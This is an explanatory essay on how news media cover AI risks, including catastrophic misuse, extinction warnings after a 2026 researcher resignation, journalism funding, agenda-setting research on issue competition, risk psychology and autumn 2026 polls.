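The companies' own statements are similarly cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, though it had not established this. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an actual attack, but it was espionage on a scale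 far below catastrophic misuse. Hackers who Anthropic believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few.

"We cannot rule it out" is a good reason to add safeguards, but it is hard to put in a headline. Shortening it to "AI can help terrorists" overstates the evidence, and readers may not follow a headline that keeps the double negative.

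### Five obstacles for reporters

Until an attack happens, catastrophic misuse gives reporters no event to cover and no victim to interview. *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (2026) describes how coverage usually surges after an event, peaks as new facts emerge and then slowly declines. Without an attack, nothing sets off that surge. A company report, a product launch or a hearing can supply a date instead, but then the people who organise it decide when the danger becomes news. The lack of a victim also makes reporting more work. Galtung and Ruge observed that one interview is enough for a story about a person, while a story about an underlying condition takes many interviews and a good deal of data.

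Companies and biologists have good reason not to publish the exact questions a model answered or the steps it described. Reporters therefore can't print the best evidence, and usually can't see it. They can still ask who ran the tests, how many people took part, and how well a comparison group did without AI. In the novice trial that Parry and colleagues used for their forecasts, for example, the researchers released completion rates for both groups without releasing a recipe. Not every newsroom can press for such figures. The local journalists in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) relied mostly on public reports, government sources and press releases, and some worried about liability if outside data proved wrong.

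**Disputed probabilities.** The survey by Parry and colleagues showed that forecasts of a major outbreak vary enormously. A reporter who quotes one figure misleads readers about how much anyone knows, but quoting the whole range may tell them very little. Disagreement makes a story livelier, but Kasperson and colleagues warn that debates between experts tend to leave the public less sure of the facts and less willing to believe officials. After the warnings of September 2026, the Irish Times columnist Linehan (2026) asked *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* and found that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". He was writing about extinction, but the same is true of coverage of biological attacks, and good answers may not exist yet in either case.

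Reporters have long depended on companies for AI news, and those companies have something to sell. *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry* describes an analysis of eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. A third of the articles were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, concluded from research on AI coverage in general that reporters often take claims about the technology at face value. Reporters depend on companies even more when the subject is an unreleased model, because only the company and the testers it chooses have used it.

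Critics suspect that the warnings are advertisements. ScheerPost's *The AI Mythos* (2026) jokes that a product able to destroy the world must be able to do wonders for a hedge fund. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that predictions of disaster "generate press and impress investors". But companies can also gain by playing a danger down. Kasperson and colleagues' example of a distrusted source was a press release from the nuclear industry, which had an interest in reassuring people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in remarks reproduced by Willison (2026), accepted that the public has a negative view of AI but blamed decades of distrust in companies and governments, not his own warnings. If the warnings are meant to sell AI, they have not made it popular with the public, though they may work better on investors.

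Few journalists are technical specialists. *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* cites a 2017 survey in which only 5% of news workers had a degree in technology. Sixth Tone found that most of the reporters behind 23 prominent Chinese investigations of AI came from social or business reporting. Their knowledge of labour and consumer rights is good preparation for a story about fake reviews, but a story on AI and pathogens needs someone who can question both a computer scientist and a virologist. Harcup and O'Neill also cite earlier research suggesting that stories which cost a lot to pursue are less likely to become news, while a well-prepared press release attracts journalists who are short of time.

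### What AI journalists say about their own coverage

Journalists who cover AI describe strong demand for frightening stories. In the interviews published by Freethink, the New Yorker writer Matthew Hutson said people naturally tend to pay more attention to threatening news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, added that congratulating a company holds nobody to account. The Guardian's Steve Rose reported that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as his article on the best cases. An essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

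This evidence is weak on the present question because the Guardian figure compares catastrophe with utopia rather than with everyday harms such as fake reviews. The successful stories were also about machines that turn on people, a plot that Benj Edwards of Ars Technica thinks decades of science fiction have prepared audiences for. Stories about biological misuse involve a human villain and a laboratory, so readers' familiarity with films like *The Terminator* may help them less.

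The people interviewed for Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* complained more about pace. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said reporters rarely check later whether a product worked because they have moved on to the next one. The researcher Felix Simon thought reporters concentrated on big model releases and underestimated the effects AI already has. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic wanted the press to focus on what is possible now and leave hypotheticals alone. His advice is sensible for features a company has promised, but applied strictly it would rule out most reporting on catastrophic misuse, which is hypothetical until somebody tries it.

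### Who pays for AI reporting

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, tries to remedy the shortage of specialists. It trains early-career reporters and places them in newsrooms for nine months, with stipends of up to $50,000. It also gives grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for individual projects, and hopes to support 1,000 stories by 2029. Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have taken its fellows. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists its funders, who include the Future of Life Institute (which organised the pause letter), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). All three also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI.

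The arrangement caused a dispute in autumn 2025, after NBC News reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained privately that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped fund the center. NBC then added a disclosure. Tarbell replied that its funders have no say over coverage and that OpenAI was attacking the reporter without addressing the facts.

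NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, but disclosure doesn't answer the harder objection that donors can influence the news without giving any instructions, by paying for more reporters on the subject they care about. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* acknowledges that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as others, but argues that the money amplifies their coverage. Tani credits the fellows with real scoops, some of them positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic. He still advises editors to think twice, given how little the public trusts the media. His own outlet, Semafor, briefly took a fellow but published none of the fellow's work.

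Technology companies have spent much more on journalism than groups worried about catastrophe have. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million over three years, though Meta, Facebook's parent, has since ended most of its funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's donation to Tarbell was between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Examiner. Groups worried about catastrophe are therefore probably not the main outside influence on technology news, though this doesn't excuse either side.

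Whether the fellowships have shifted attention towards catastrophic misuse is a separate question. The NBC story was about legal threats, and nothing in the complaint concerned weapons. Weapons, warfare and extremism together made up only about 1% of the sample Allaham's team sorted by hand, so the funding had not made the subject common by October 2024. Researchers could measure the funding's later effect by comparing fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same beat.

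### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The accompanying technical document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes "a striking leap" in test scores. Trent reports in *Anthropic's Mythos* that the company declined to release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Selected organisations got access so that they could secure their own software.

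No attack had happened, but the announcement had other features that made it newsworthy, as Galtung and Ruge would predict. It had a date, a powerful company, a possible effect on almost everyone with a computer, and an element of surprise, since firms rarely refuse to sell their best product. Lusthaus (2026), who writes about cybercrime, noted that early reports speculated about the hacking threat the model could pose.

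Others thought reporters had been too trusting. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport complained that many had taken Anthropic at its word and covered the release as a catastrophe, although some early independent tests suggested only a modest advance on an older model. He proposed discounting companies' claims almost entirely until outsiders can verify them. *Against credulous AI hype* criticised the podcaster Rob Wiblin for suggesting that a model so good at finding software flaws would be hard to contain, arguing that people could use the same skill to build stronger controls. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* called the model a step up, but perhaps a less dramatic one than people feared. Gary Marcus, often a harsh critic of AI companies, credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying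 new report on Mythos?*, and added that a system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent.

Few outsiders could use the model, so readers had little evidence for judging Anthropic's description of it. If the description was accurate, readers who discounted it almost entirely, as Newport did, would have ignored a real danger, but if it was exaggerated, the most alarmed coverage gave Anthropic free advertising.

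The first wave of stories followed the announcement on 7 April. The model already had its abilities before then, but only Anthropic and its testers knew of them, and the company chose when everyone else found out. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If coverage followed danger, we would expect a second wave of stories around then, unless editors believed the safeguards worked. A daily count of stories would show whether there was one.

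### When readers can see the disruption

A danger can also become news by interrupting something people use. For example, security researchers might find two critical flaws in a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. If news of the flaws leaked before fixes were ready, people might fear that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. Several well-known sites might limit access for a day, even if no mass attack followed.

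In this invented case, reporters would face few of the usual obstacles. The fixes would be public, any website owner could check which version a server was running, and nobody would have to rely on an AI company's claims about an unreleased model. Readers could also see the effect when they tried to open a familiar site.

It would be harder to tell what prompted the coverage. Journalists couldn't report the risk to websites before anyone knew about the flaws. The leak, the fixes and the restrictions would then come so close together that timing alone couldn't separate their effects. Specialist outlets would probably cover such flaws anyway, so the restrictions would matter more to general newsrooms, whose audiences have no other reason to care about a programming language. Researchers could test this by checking whether general coverage fell once the sites reopened, although servers without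 the fixes would still be exposed.

A model's new skill at hacking can lead to visible repairs, and a flaw in common software can close a website for an afternoon. Both give reporters an event to cover, and biological misuse has no close equivalent. When a model gets better at helping with pathogens, nothing that readers use stops working. Until someone attempts an attack, readers will mostly hear about the improvement when a company publishes a safety report or an employee speaks publicly.

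## Whether stories about one AI risk displace stories about another

Six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, AI led the evening news on American television. Critics such as Ethan Mollick complained that talk of extinction leaves no room for anything else. Whether they are right depends partly on how much the news can cover at once. Media scholars have studied that question for half a century, mostly by looking at subjects such as war, the economy and the environment.

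### Why news space might run out

The economist Anthony Downs proposed in 1972 that public interest in many problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". At the start, experts may be alarmed but the public hardly notices. Then a dramatic event causes public alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem. Enthusiasm drops once people learn what a solution would cost, and interest fades as they become bored or discouraged. After that, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention. Downs added that by the time interest fades, a newer problem is usually starting to alarm the public.

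The cycle could happen without competition, since people might tire of hearing about fake reviews even if no other story replaced them. Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave competition a much larger role in 1988. They argued that every public arena, such as a newspaper, a newscast or a legislature, has a limited "carrying capacity", so the number of problems that get attention depends on the available pages, minutes and hearings, and much less on how many harmful conditions exist. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, saw no conflict between the two theories. In their view, competition drives attention up and down, and the cycle is the resulting pattern.

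Some of these limits are easy to measure. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, noted that an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for news, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of the New York Times usually had seven or eight. Websites have no such limit on space, but a reporter who spends the day covering Coxon's resignation can't also cover fake reviews that day.

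Even if news outlets could publish only a fixed number of stories, more coverage of extinction might barely reduce coverage of everyday AI harms, because those harms are such a small part of the news. Suppose a group of outlets can publish 10,000 stories a week, and 40 of them are about everyday AI harms. If 200 extra stories about extinction replaced stories on all other subjects in equal proportion, each subject would lose about 2% of its stories. Everyday AI harms would lose about one story, while larger subjects such as sport and politics would lose far more.

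The loss is much larger if the competition takes place inside a small team. Suppose the same 40 stories come from specialist reporters who can write only 100 stories about AI a week, and none of those 100 are currently about extinction. If the reporters start writing 30 about extinction and cut everything else in proportion, the 40 stories become 28. Anyone who claims that one AI risk crowds out another therefore needs to specify whether the limit is the space in the whole newspaper, the time of its AI reporters, or perhaps the single AI item in a newscast.

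### Zhu's zero-sum model

Zhu turned the idea of competition into an equation. It describes public concern, not news space, but news coverage is what moves people from one concern to another:

Δ*P* = *b* Σ(*M* × *Qᵢ*) − *c* Σ(*Nᵢ* × *P*)

Here *P* is the share of the public who call the main issue the most important one, Δ*P* is the change in that share, and *M* is the number of news stories about the main issue. For each competing issue *i*, *Qᵢ* is the share of the public who call it most important, and *Nᵢ* is the number of stories about it. Σ adds up the results for all competing issues, and *b* and *c* measure how strongly stories change which issue people call most important. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the previous period.

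Zhu calls the part with *M* × *Qᵢ* recruitment, because stories about the main issue win over people who were worried about something else. The part with *Nᵢ* × *P* is called defection, because stories about other issues draw away people who were worried about the main one.

Suppose 10% of people worry most about AI-assisted weapons and 30% about AI scams. There are 20 stories about weapons and 60 about scams, and *b* and *c* are both 0.01. Recruitment adds 0.01 × 20 × 30%, or 6 percentage points, to concern about weapons. Defection removes 0.01 × 60 × 10%, which is also 6 points, so concern about weapons stays at 10%. If scam stories rise to 80, defection grows to 8 points and concern about weapons drops to 8%, even though coverage of weapons hasn't changed.

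This is what people fear when they complain that everyday harms draw attention away from catastrophic ones. But the model can't be evidence that it happens, because Zhu built in the competition by assuming that a person can start to worry about weapons only by giving up another worry.

Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using data from June 1990 to April 1991. He compared the number of stories on the New York Times front page and the ABC, CBS and NBC evening newscasts with the results of 16 polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem.

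As he expected, news about the deficit and news about the war each drew people away from concern about the other. Deficit news did so mostly around the government shutdown of October 1990, and war news did so after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as American troops built up in the Gulf. The two effects were about equally strong, with coefficients of 0.53 and 0.47.

News about the deficit or the war, by contrast, increased concern about the recession, perhaps because reporters often speculated about how a war or a deficit would affect the economy. News about the recession seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but that result was not statistically significant. Zhu counts four of the six relationships as support for competition, but only two of those four were significant. The other two relationships were significant in the opposite direction.

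Zhu also had only 16 polls to cover 48 weeks, so he filled in at least 32 of the weekly figures by drawing straight lines between polls. A poll that asks for the single most important problem also forces issues to compete. If more people name the war, fewer can name anything else, even if they are just as worried about other issues as before. People can worry about more than one issue at a time, though the number is limited. In studies Zhu mentions that let people name as many issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

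In a preliminary test of an earlier version of Zhu's model, the competition came mainly from people's existing worries about other issues, and much less from past news coverage of those issues. If that is right, running fewer stories about fake reviews might do little to raise concern about biological attacks.

### Disasters during the Olympics

The best evidence that one story can displace another comes from coverage of foreign disasters. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) describes a storm in India in May 1999 that reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government. The networks did cover a similar storm about a year earlier, when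 there was less other news, and its victims received relief.

A difference between two storms could be due to chance, so Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The main American networks covered about one in ten, and the government's foreign disaster office sent relief to about one in five. A simple comparison of disasters with and without coverage would be misleading, because the worst disasters tend to get both coverage and relief.

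They therefore looked for things that affect coverage but have nothing to do with how bad a disaster is. One is the Olympic Games, and another is what they call news pressure, the time newscasts spend on their top three items. On the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, those items averaged 16 and a half minutes, and NBC covered nothing else.

Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news than one at another time, and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. They calculate that it would need to kill three times as many people as a disaster on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. When the top three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer than usual over the 40 days after a disaster, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.

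These figures also give an estimate of what a news story does. Each extra minute for the top items reduced the chance of coverage by 1.63 points and the chance of relief by 1.19. If the extra minute affected relief only by keeping disasters out of the news, then

effect of coverage on relief = 1.19 / 1.63 ≈ 0.73

so a story raised the chance of relief by about 73 percentage points. With more controls, the estimate was 68 points. It applies only to disasters that get into the news when little else is happening. For disasters in general, they think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points, since an enormous earthquake will bring relief whether or not it leads the news.

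The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 25 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 points to nearly 100. The same calculation with the Olympics alone gives about 110 points, which is impossible for a probability. Officials may also pay less attention to disasters because they are watching the Olympics themselves. Eisensee and Strömberg checked for this kind of distraction by dropping the periods with the most other news. The estimated effects were similar or larger, though much less certain.

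The study is strong evidence that a big event can displace news coverage of an unrelated one, and that the lost coverage can have consequences outside the newsroom. But its data end in 2002 and come from newscasts that lasted half an hour, or an hour on CNN. A news website doesn't have that time limit, so it can cover both the Olympics and a flood. Two AI risks are also much more closely related than the Olympics and a flood, and coverage of one may draw attention to the other.

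### Related stories can attract attention

Eisensee and Strömberg found some evidence of this in the same data. A disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. They had wondered whether the media get tired of disasters, and this result suggests otherwise. An editor who has just covered an earthquake in Turkey may be more interested in one in Peru.

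Environmental news is a closer comparison with AI because it also covers many dangers under one broad heading. Lyytimäki (2015) writes in *Prospects for environmental communication* that studies comparing several environmental issues are rare, and names Djerf-Pierre's work on Swedish television as an exception. Djerf-Pierre (2012) examined every environmental story in the main public-service news programme between 1961 and 2010. When the programme covered one kind of environmental problem more, it usually covered others more as well.

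This positive correlation over 50 years does not prove that one story caused the next. A green party's success or a large international conference might have increased coverage of every environmental problem at once. Still, if environmental problems had mainly been competing for a fixed amount of attention, attention to one should have fallen as attention to another rose. Zhu mentions similar research on AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of each was either independent of the others or reinforced them.

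Related subjects can also compete for attention. After the South Korean ferry Sewol sank in 2014, people blamed both the government and the ferry's owner. Over the next four months, when one got more attention, the other tended to get less, in online news, on blogs and on Twitter. The pattern was the same in outlets with different political views.

The ferry's owner and the government were competing answers to the question of who was to blame. Fake reviews and biological attacks usually don't compete in this way, so they are more like the Swedish environmental problems. They may compete when an interviewer has time for only one question about what people should fear from AI, or when a politician wants a single reason for a new law.

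A large enough event can also overshadow a whole field for a while. In the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, the war in Ukraine at first pushed environmental issues into the background, but coverage of them recovered within the year. A count of stories from only the first weeks would have missed this recovery. Some journalists presented the energy crisis as an opportunity for the environment.

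Longer declines in coverage are harder to explain. *Cycle of silence*, published in The Conversation, describes Richard Thomas's comparison of the BBC's and ITV's main weekday evening bulletins in 2007 and 2014. By 2014, coverage of the economy had grown considerably and environmental issues had almost disappeared. The financial crisis might have pushed out environmental stories, or editors might have lost interest in climate change for other reasons, and comparing two years of bulletins can't show which explanation is right.

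### When a share falls but the number rises

A subject's share of coverage can fall even as the number of stories about it grows. Suppose that a dramatic resignation triples the number of AI stories from 100 to 300 a week:

| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about everyday harms | 40 | 60 |
| Other AI stories | 60 | 240 |
| All AI stories | 100 | 300 |
| Everyday harms as a share of all AI stories | 40% | 20% |

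The share of stories about everyday harms has halved, but readers now have 20 more of these stories each week than before.

The rise from 40 to 60 doesn't rule out displacement either. Suppose a court had just begun a big trial over AI-written reviews, and editors would have run 75 stories about everyday harms that week if nobody had resigned. The resignation then displaced 15 stories, although the total rose. If they would have run only 45, the resignation brought 15 extra. In general:

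displaced stories = stories expected without the surge − stories that actually appeared

A negative result means that the surge attracted stories. The hard part is estimating the expected number, which nobody can observe.

Rankings have the same weakness as shares, because a risk can lose first place while the number of stories about it increases. An analysis of Twitter trends in FREE Policy Briefs points out that a war-related topic can grow from one day to the next and still drop out of a country's five most popular hashtags. Similarly, the CARMA report found that cybercrime and other risks overtook loss of control in early 2026, but the number of stories about loss of control could still have increased.

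For a reader who sees only three AI stories a week, the share of coverage about scams still matters more than the number of stories published, because adding many stories about extinction makes it less likely that any of the three is about a scam. In the example, the chance that at least one is drops from about 78% to about 49%. Extinction stories could therefore displace scam stories in what people read even if newsrooms publish as many scam stories as before.

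### From Coxon's resignation to the evening news

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

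The specialist press picked up the story within hours. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also included a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Agreement from a senior colleague probably made the story much stronger, because Anthropic could no longer easily dismiss Coxon as a lone malcontent.

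The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. A post on X has fewer readers than views, because one person can account for several views and many people scroll past without reading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* described "shock waves" through the AI industry and far beyond.

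President Trump joined in on Monday 14 September. In posts quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". That evening AI was the top story on ABC, NBC and CBS. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accused ABC and NBC of echoing hysterical fears but thought CBS let viewers decide for themselves. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that exists to criticise the media, so his account of what led the news is more useful than his description of its tone.

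The newscasts aired six days after the viral posts. In that time industry leaders had called for a slowdown, and AFP had reported Trump's posts about an hour before the newscasts began. A president who attacks a warning adds conflict and power to a story, two of the qualities editors look for. Coxon's resignation may have been necessary for the coverage but not enough to put AI at the top of the news.

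The story then became partly about Trump and the press. The next day, Basu wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that the president had made the debate over AI safety personal. On 18 September, the Fox News columnist Graham compared the networks' warnings to past panic about global warming in *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), and named the anchors Savannah Guthrie, David Muir and Tom Llamas. A day later, the public radio programme On the Media devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), to the "feverish debate". Linehan's complaint that the coverage offered too few answers came on 22 September.

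Graham thought the networks were spreading panic, while Linehan wanted them to help readers decide whom to believe. Neither complaint is evidence that stories about other AI risks had disappeared.

AI was still on television at the end of the month. On 30 September, Houck (2026) attacked ABC and CBS in another NewsBusters article, *We Are DOOMED*, for criticising a White House summit on AI that had produced no regulations. By then the news was as much about what the government would do as about Coxon's original warning.

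### The claim that someone organised the publicity

Trump also said that a "SICK conspiracy" was behind opposition to AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Bonilla made the related accusation that the media "appear to have launched a campaign" to help the AI industry write its own rules.

An established outlet can report an accusation without confirming it. Three networks leading with the same subject isn't much evidence of a plan either, since their editors watch the same events and one another. Coxon clearly wanted publicity, as he chose to resign in public. Showing that others organised the coverage would require evidence such as payments, shared instructions or messages arranged in advance between campaigners and newsrooms.

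Trump accused people of trying to hold the industry back, while Bonilla accused the media of helping it. It would be difficult for both accusations to be true of the same newscasts, and neither may be.

### Mostly about loss of control

Coxon warned about loss of control. He wrote that future systems would be able to "hack anything", but as an example of how powerful they would become rather than of how criminals might use them. Trump's reply was about machines that take over and robots that march into cities. On 14 September The Week's *Evening Review* (2026) headlined its lead item "Will AI end humanity?"

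Counting September's coverage as attention to catastrophic misuse would therefore be a mistake. A viewer could have watched a long report on Coxon without hearing that someone might use AI to make a pathogen. Talk of extinction that month might have reduced or increased attention to biological attacks, just as it might have for fake reviews.

It could have helped in several ways. Trump's attack tied AI safety to data centres, which many communities already opposed because they use water and power. Critics who called the warnings a distraction wrote columns listing the harms they thought deserved more attention, which put those harms in the news. An editor who wanted a follow-up might have asked a biologist which AI dangers were most realistic.

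### What to count before and after 8 September

The reports from September describe which stories were prominent, but they don't show whether other stories went unpublished as a result. To find out, researchers could count AI stories in the same outlets over three consecutive four-week periods, with the second starting on the date of Coxon's resignation. They would need separate totals for everyday harms, catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

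Researchers should also separate reports of new harms from columns that mention harms only to complain about distraction. Otherwise, a column complaining that nobody writes about scams would count as a story about scams. They should count television and website stories separately because a newscast, unlike a website, has a fixed length.

The date of Coxon's resignation is useful, like the dates of the Olympics, because it didn't depend on the events whose coverage it might have displaced. A sudden drop in stories about fake reviews that week would therefore suggest displacement. But other events that autumn, including the campaign for the November midterm elections, could also have taken space from every kind of AI story.

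Stories about consumer fraud that doesn't involve AI could serve as a comparison. If they held steady while stories about AI fraud fell, AI reporters had probably moved to the extinction story. If both fell, the cause could be a general shortage of space or the election. Comparing the same weeks in earlier election years would help to tell which. A rise in AI fraud stories alone would suggest that interest in extinction had drawn attention to everyday harms.

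Small story counts would make the results hard to interpret. Suppose the outlets ran 60 stories about everyday harms in the week before the resignation and 50 in the week after. If stories appear independently, chance typically changes such a difference by about √(60 + 50), or 10.5 stories, so a drop of 10 could easily be due to chance. With four weeks on each side, a fall from 240 to 200 would be 1.9 times the typical chance variation, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. News stories come in clusters, which increases chance variation, so researchers would need an even larger difference.

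Changes in coverage of catastrophic misuse are harder to detect because there are so few stories. If the outlets published 16 in the first four weeks and eight in the next four, coverage would have halved, but chance could still explain the difference. Allaham's team collected an American sample with about 235 articles a month that reported harm. If 0.6% of those concerned weapons that could kill large numbers of people, the lower of the two possibilities considered earlier, the sample would have included one or two such articles a month. A study of September 2026 would need a far larger sample to detect even a big change.

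Such a count would test whether talk of extinction displaces other AI stories, but not whether stories about everyday harms displace those about catastrophic misuse. To test that, researchers need a sudden surge of stories about an everyday harm. Coverage of the Chicago Sun-Times reading list of May 2025 is a good candidate, because the list's timing was unrelated to biological weapons.

But Anthropic also announced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 that month, which would have increased the number of stories about misuse and could hide any drop caused by coverage of the reading list. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing newspapers that ran several stories about the invented books with similar newspapers that ran none, and checking how many in each group also reported Anthropic's announcement.

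## What people worry about and whether one worry reduces another

Worries come from experience, films and conversation as well as from news coverage, so readers may keep worrying about fake reviews after a newspaper stops writing about them. Psychologists have also found several habits of judgement that make people worry too much about some dangers and too little about others.

### How people judge risks

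People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this shortcut availability. In a 1973 experiment, they played people recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was in the majority.

Most people can easily remember a scam message or a chatbot's mistake, but nobody can remember an epidemic that someone started with the help of AI. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Everyday harms should therefore seem more likely than catastrophic misuse, which is correct. The heuristic becomes misleading when a vivid case is rare. For example, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic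 to Concrete* that the story of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be.

Dread can make people more afraid of catastrophes than of common dangers. Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they seemed. Slovic reported in 1987 that most of these ratings reflected two factors, how much people dread a hazard and how unfamiliar it is. People dread a hazard most if they can't control it and it could kill many people at once. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people see coronavirus and climate change, also found a link between dread and perceived threat.

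Unlike fake reviews, an engineered epidemic would be deadly, invisible and hard to control. People who think about such an epidemic at all may therefore fear it more than the expected number of deaths would justify.

People are also less sensitive to probability when an outcome frightens them. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the outcome was losing $20 instead, the medians were $1 and $18. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. Someone who vividly imagines an AI-assisted epidemic might be nearly as worried by a yearly chance of 0.005% as by one of 1%, though many people may never have imagined one.

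William Desvousges and his colleagues ran the best-known test of whether people respond to the size of a harm. They asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People offered almost the same amount to save 100 times as many birds, though this is less absurd than it looks because the researchers also told them that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population.

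Insensitivity to scale can make people worry less about both everyday AI harms and catastrophic misuse. An epidemic that kills ten million people may not seem much worse than one that kills 100,000. Fake reviews matter mainly because they mislead so many shoppers, so a person who pictures one disappointed buyer will underestimate that harm too. So we can't predict from psychology alone which kind will worry people more.

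### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September.

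In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. If 80% gave each answer, at least 60% must have given both.

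Some people expressed both concerns in the same interview. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who worried most about jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night, but he also mentioned the killer robots of *The Terminator*.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, is the poll that comes closest to asking about catastrophic misuse. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, even though the news that month was mostly about losing control of AI.

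However, the 52% doesn't specifically measure concern about biological or cyber attacks, because "harm to humanity" might have made respondents think of war or propaganda. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, summarised the result as worry about people using AI "to do harm to others", which would include ordinary fraud.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. The figures were 55% and 34% in the previous edition, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March. If talk of extinction had driven out concern about daily life, the share expecting more harm should have fallen noticeably.

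The March poll had 1,397 adult respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. With two polls of that size, the true change could range from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. A collapse in everyday concern is therefore very unlikely, but a modest decline is possible.

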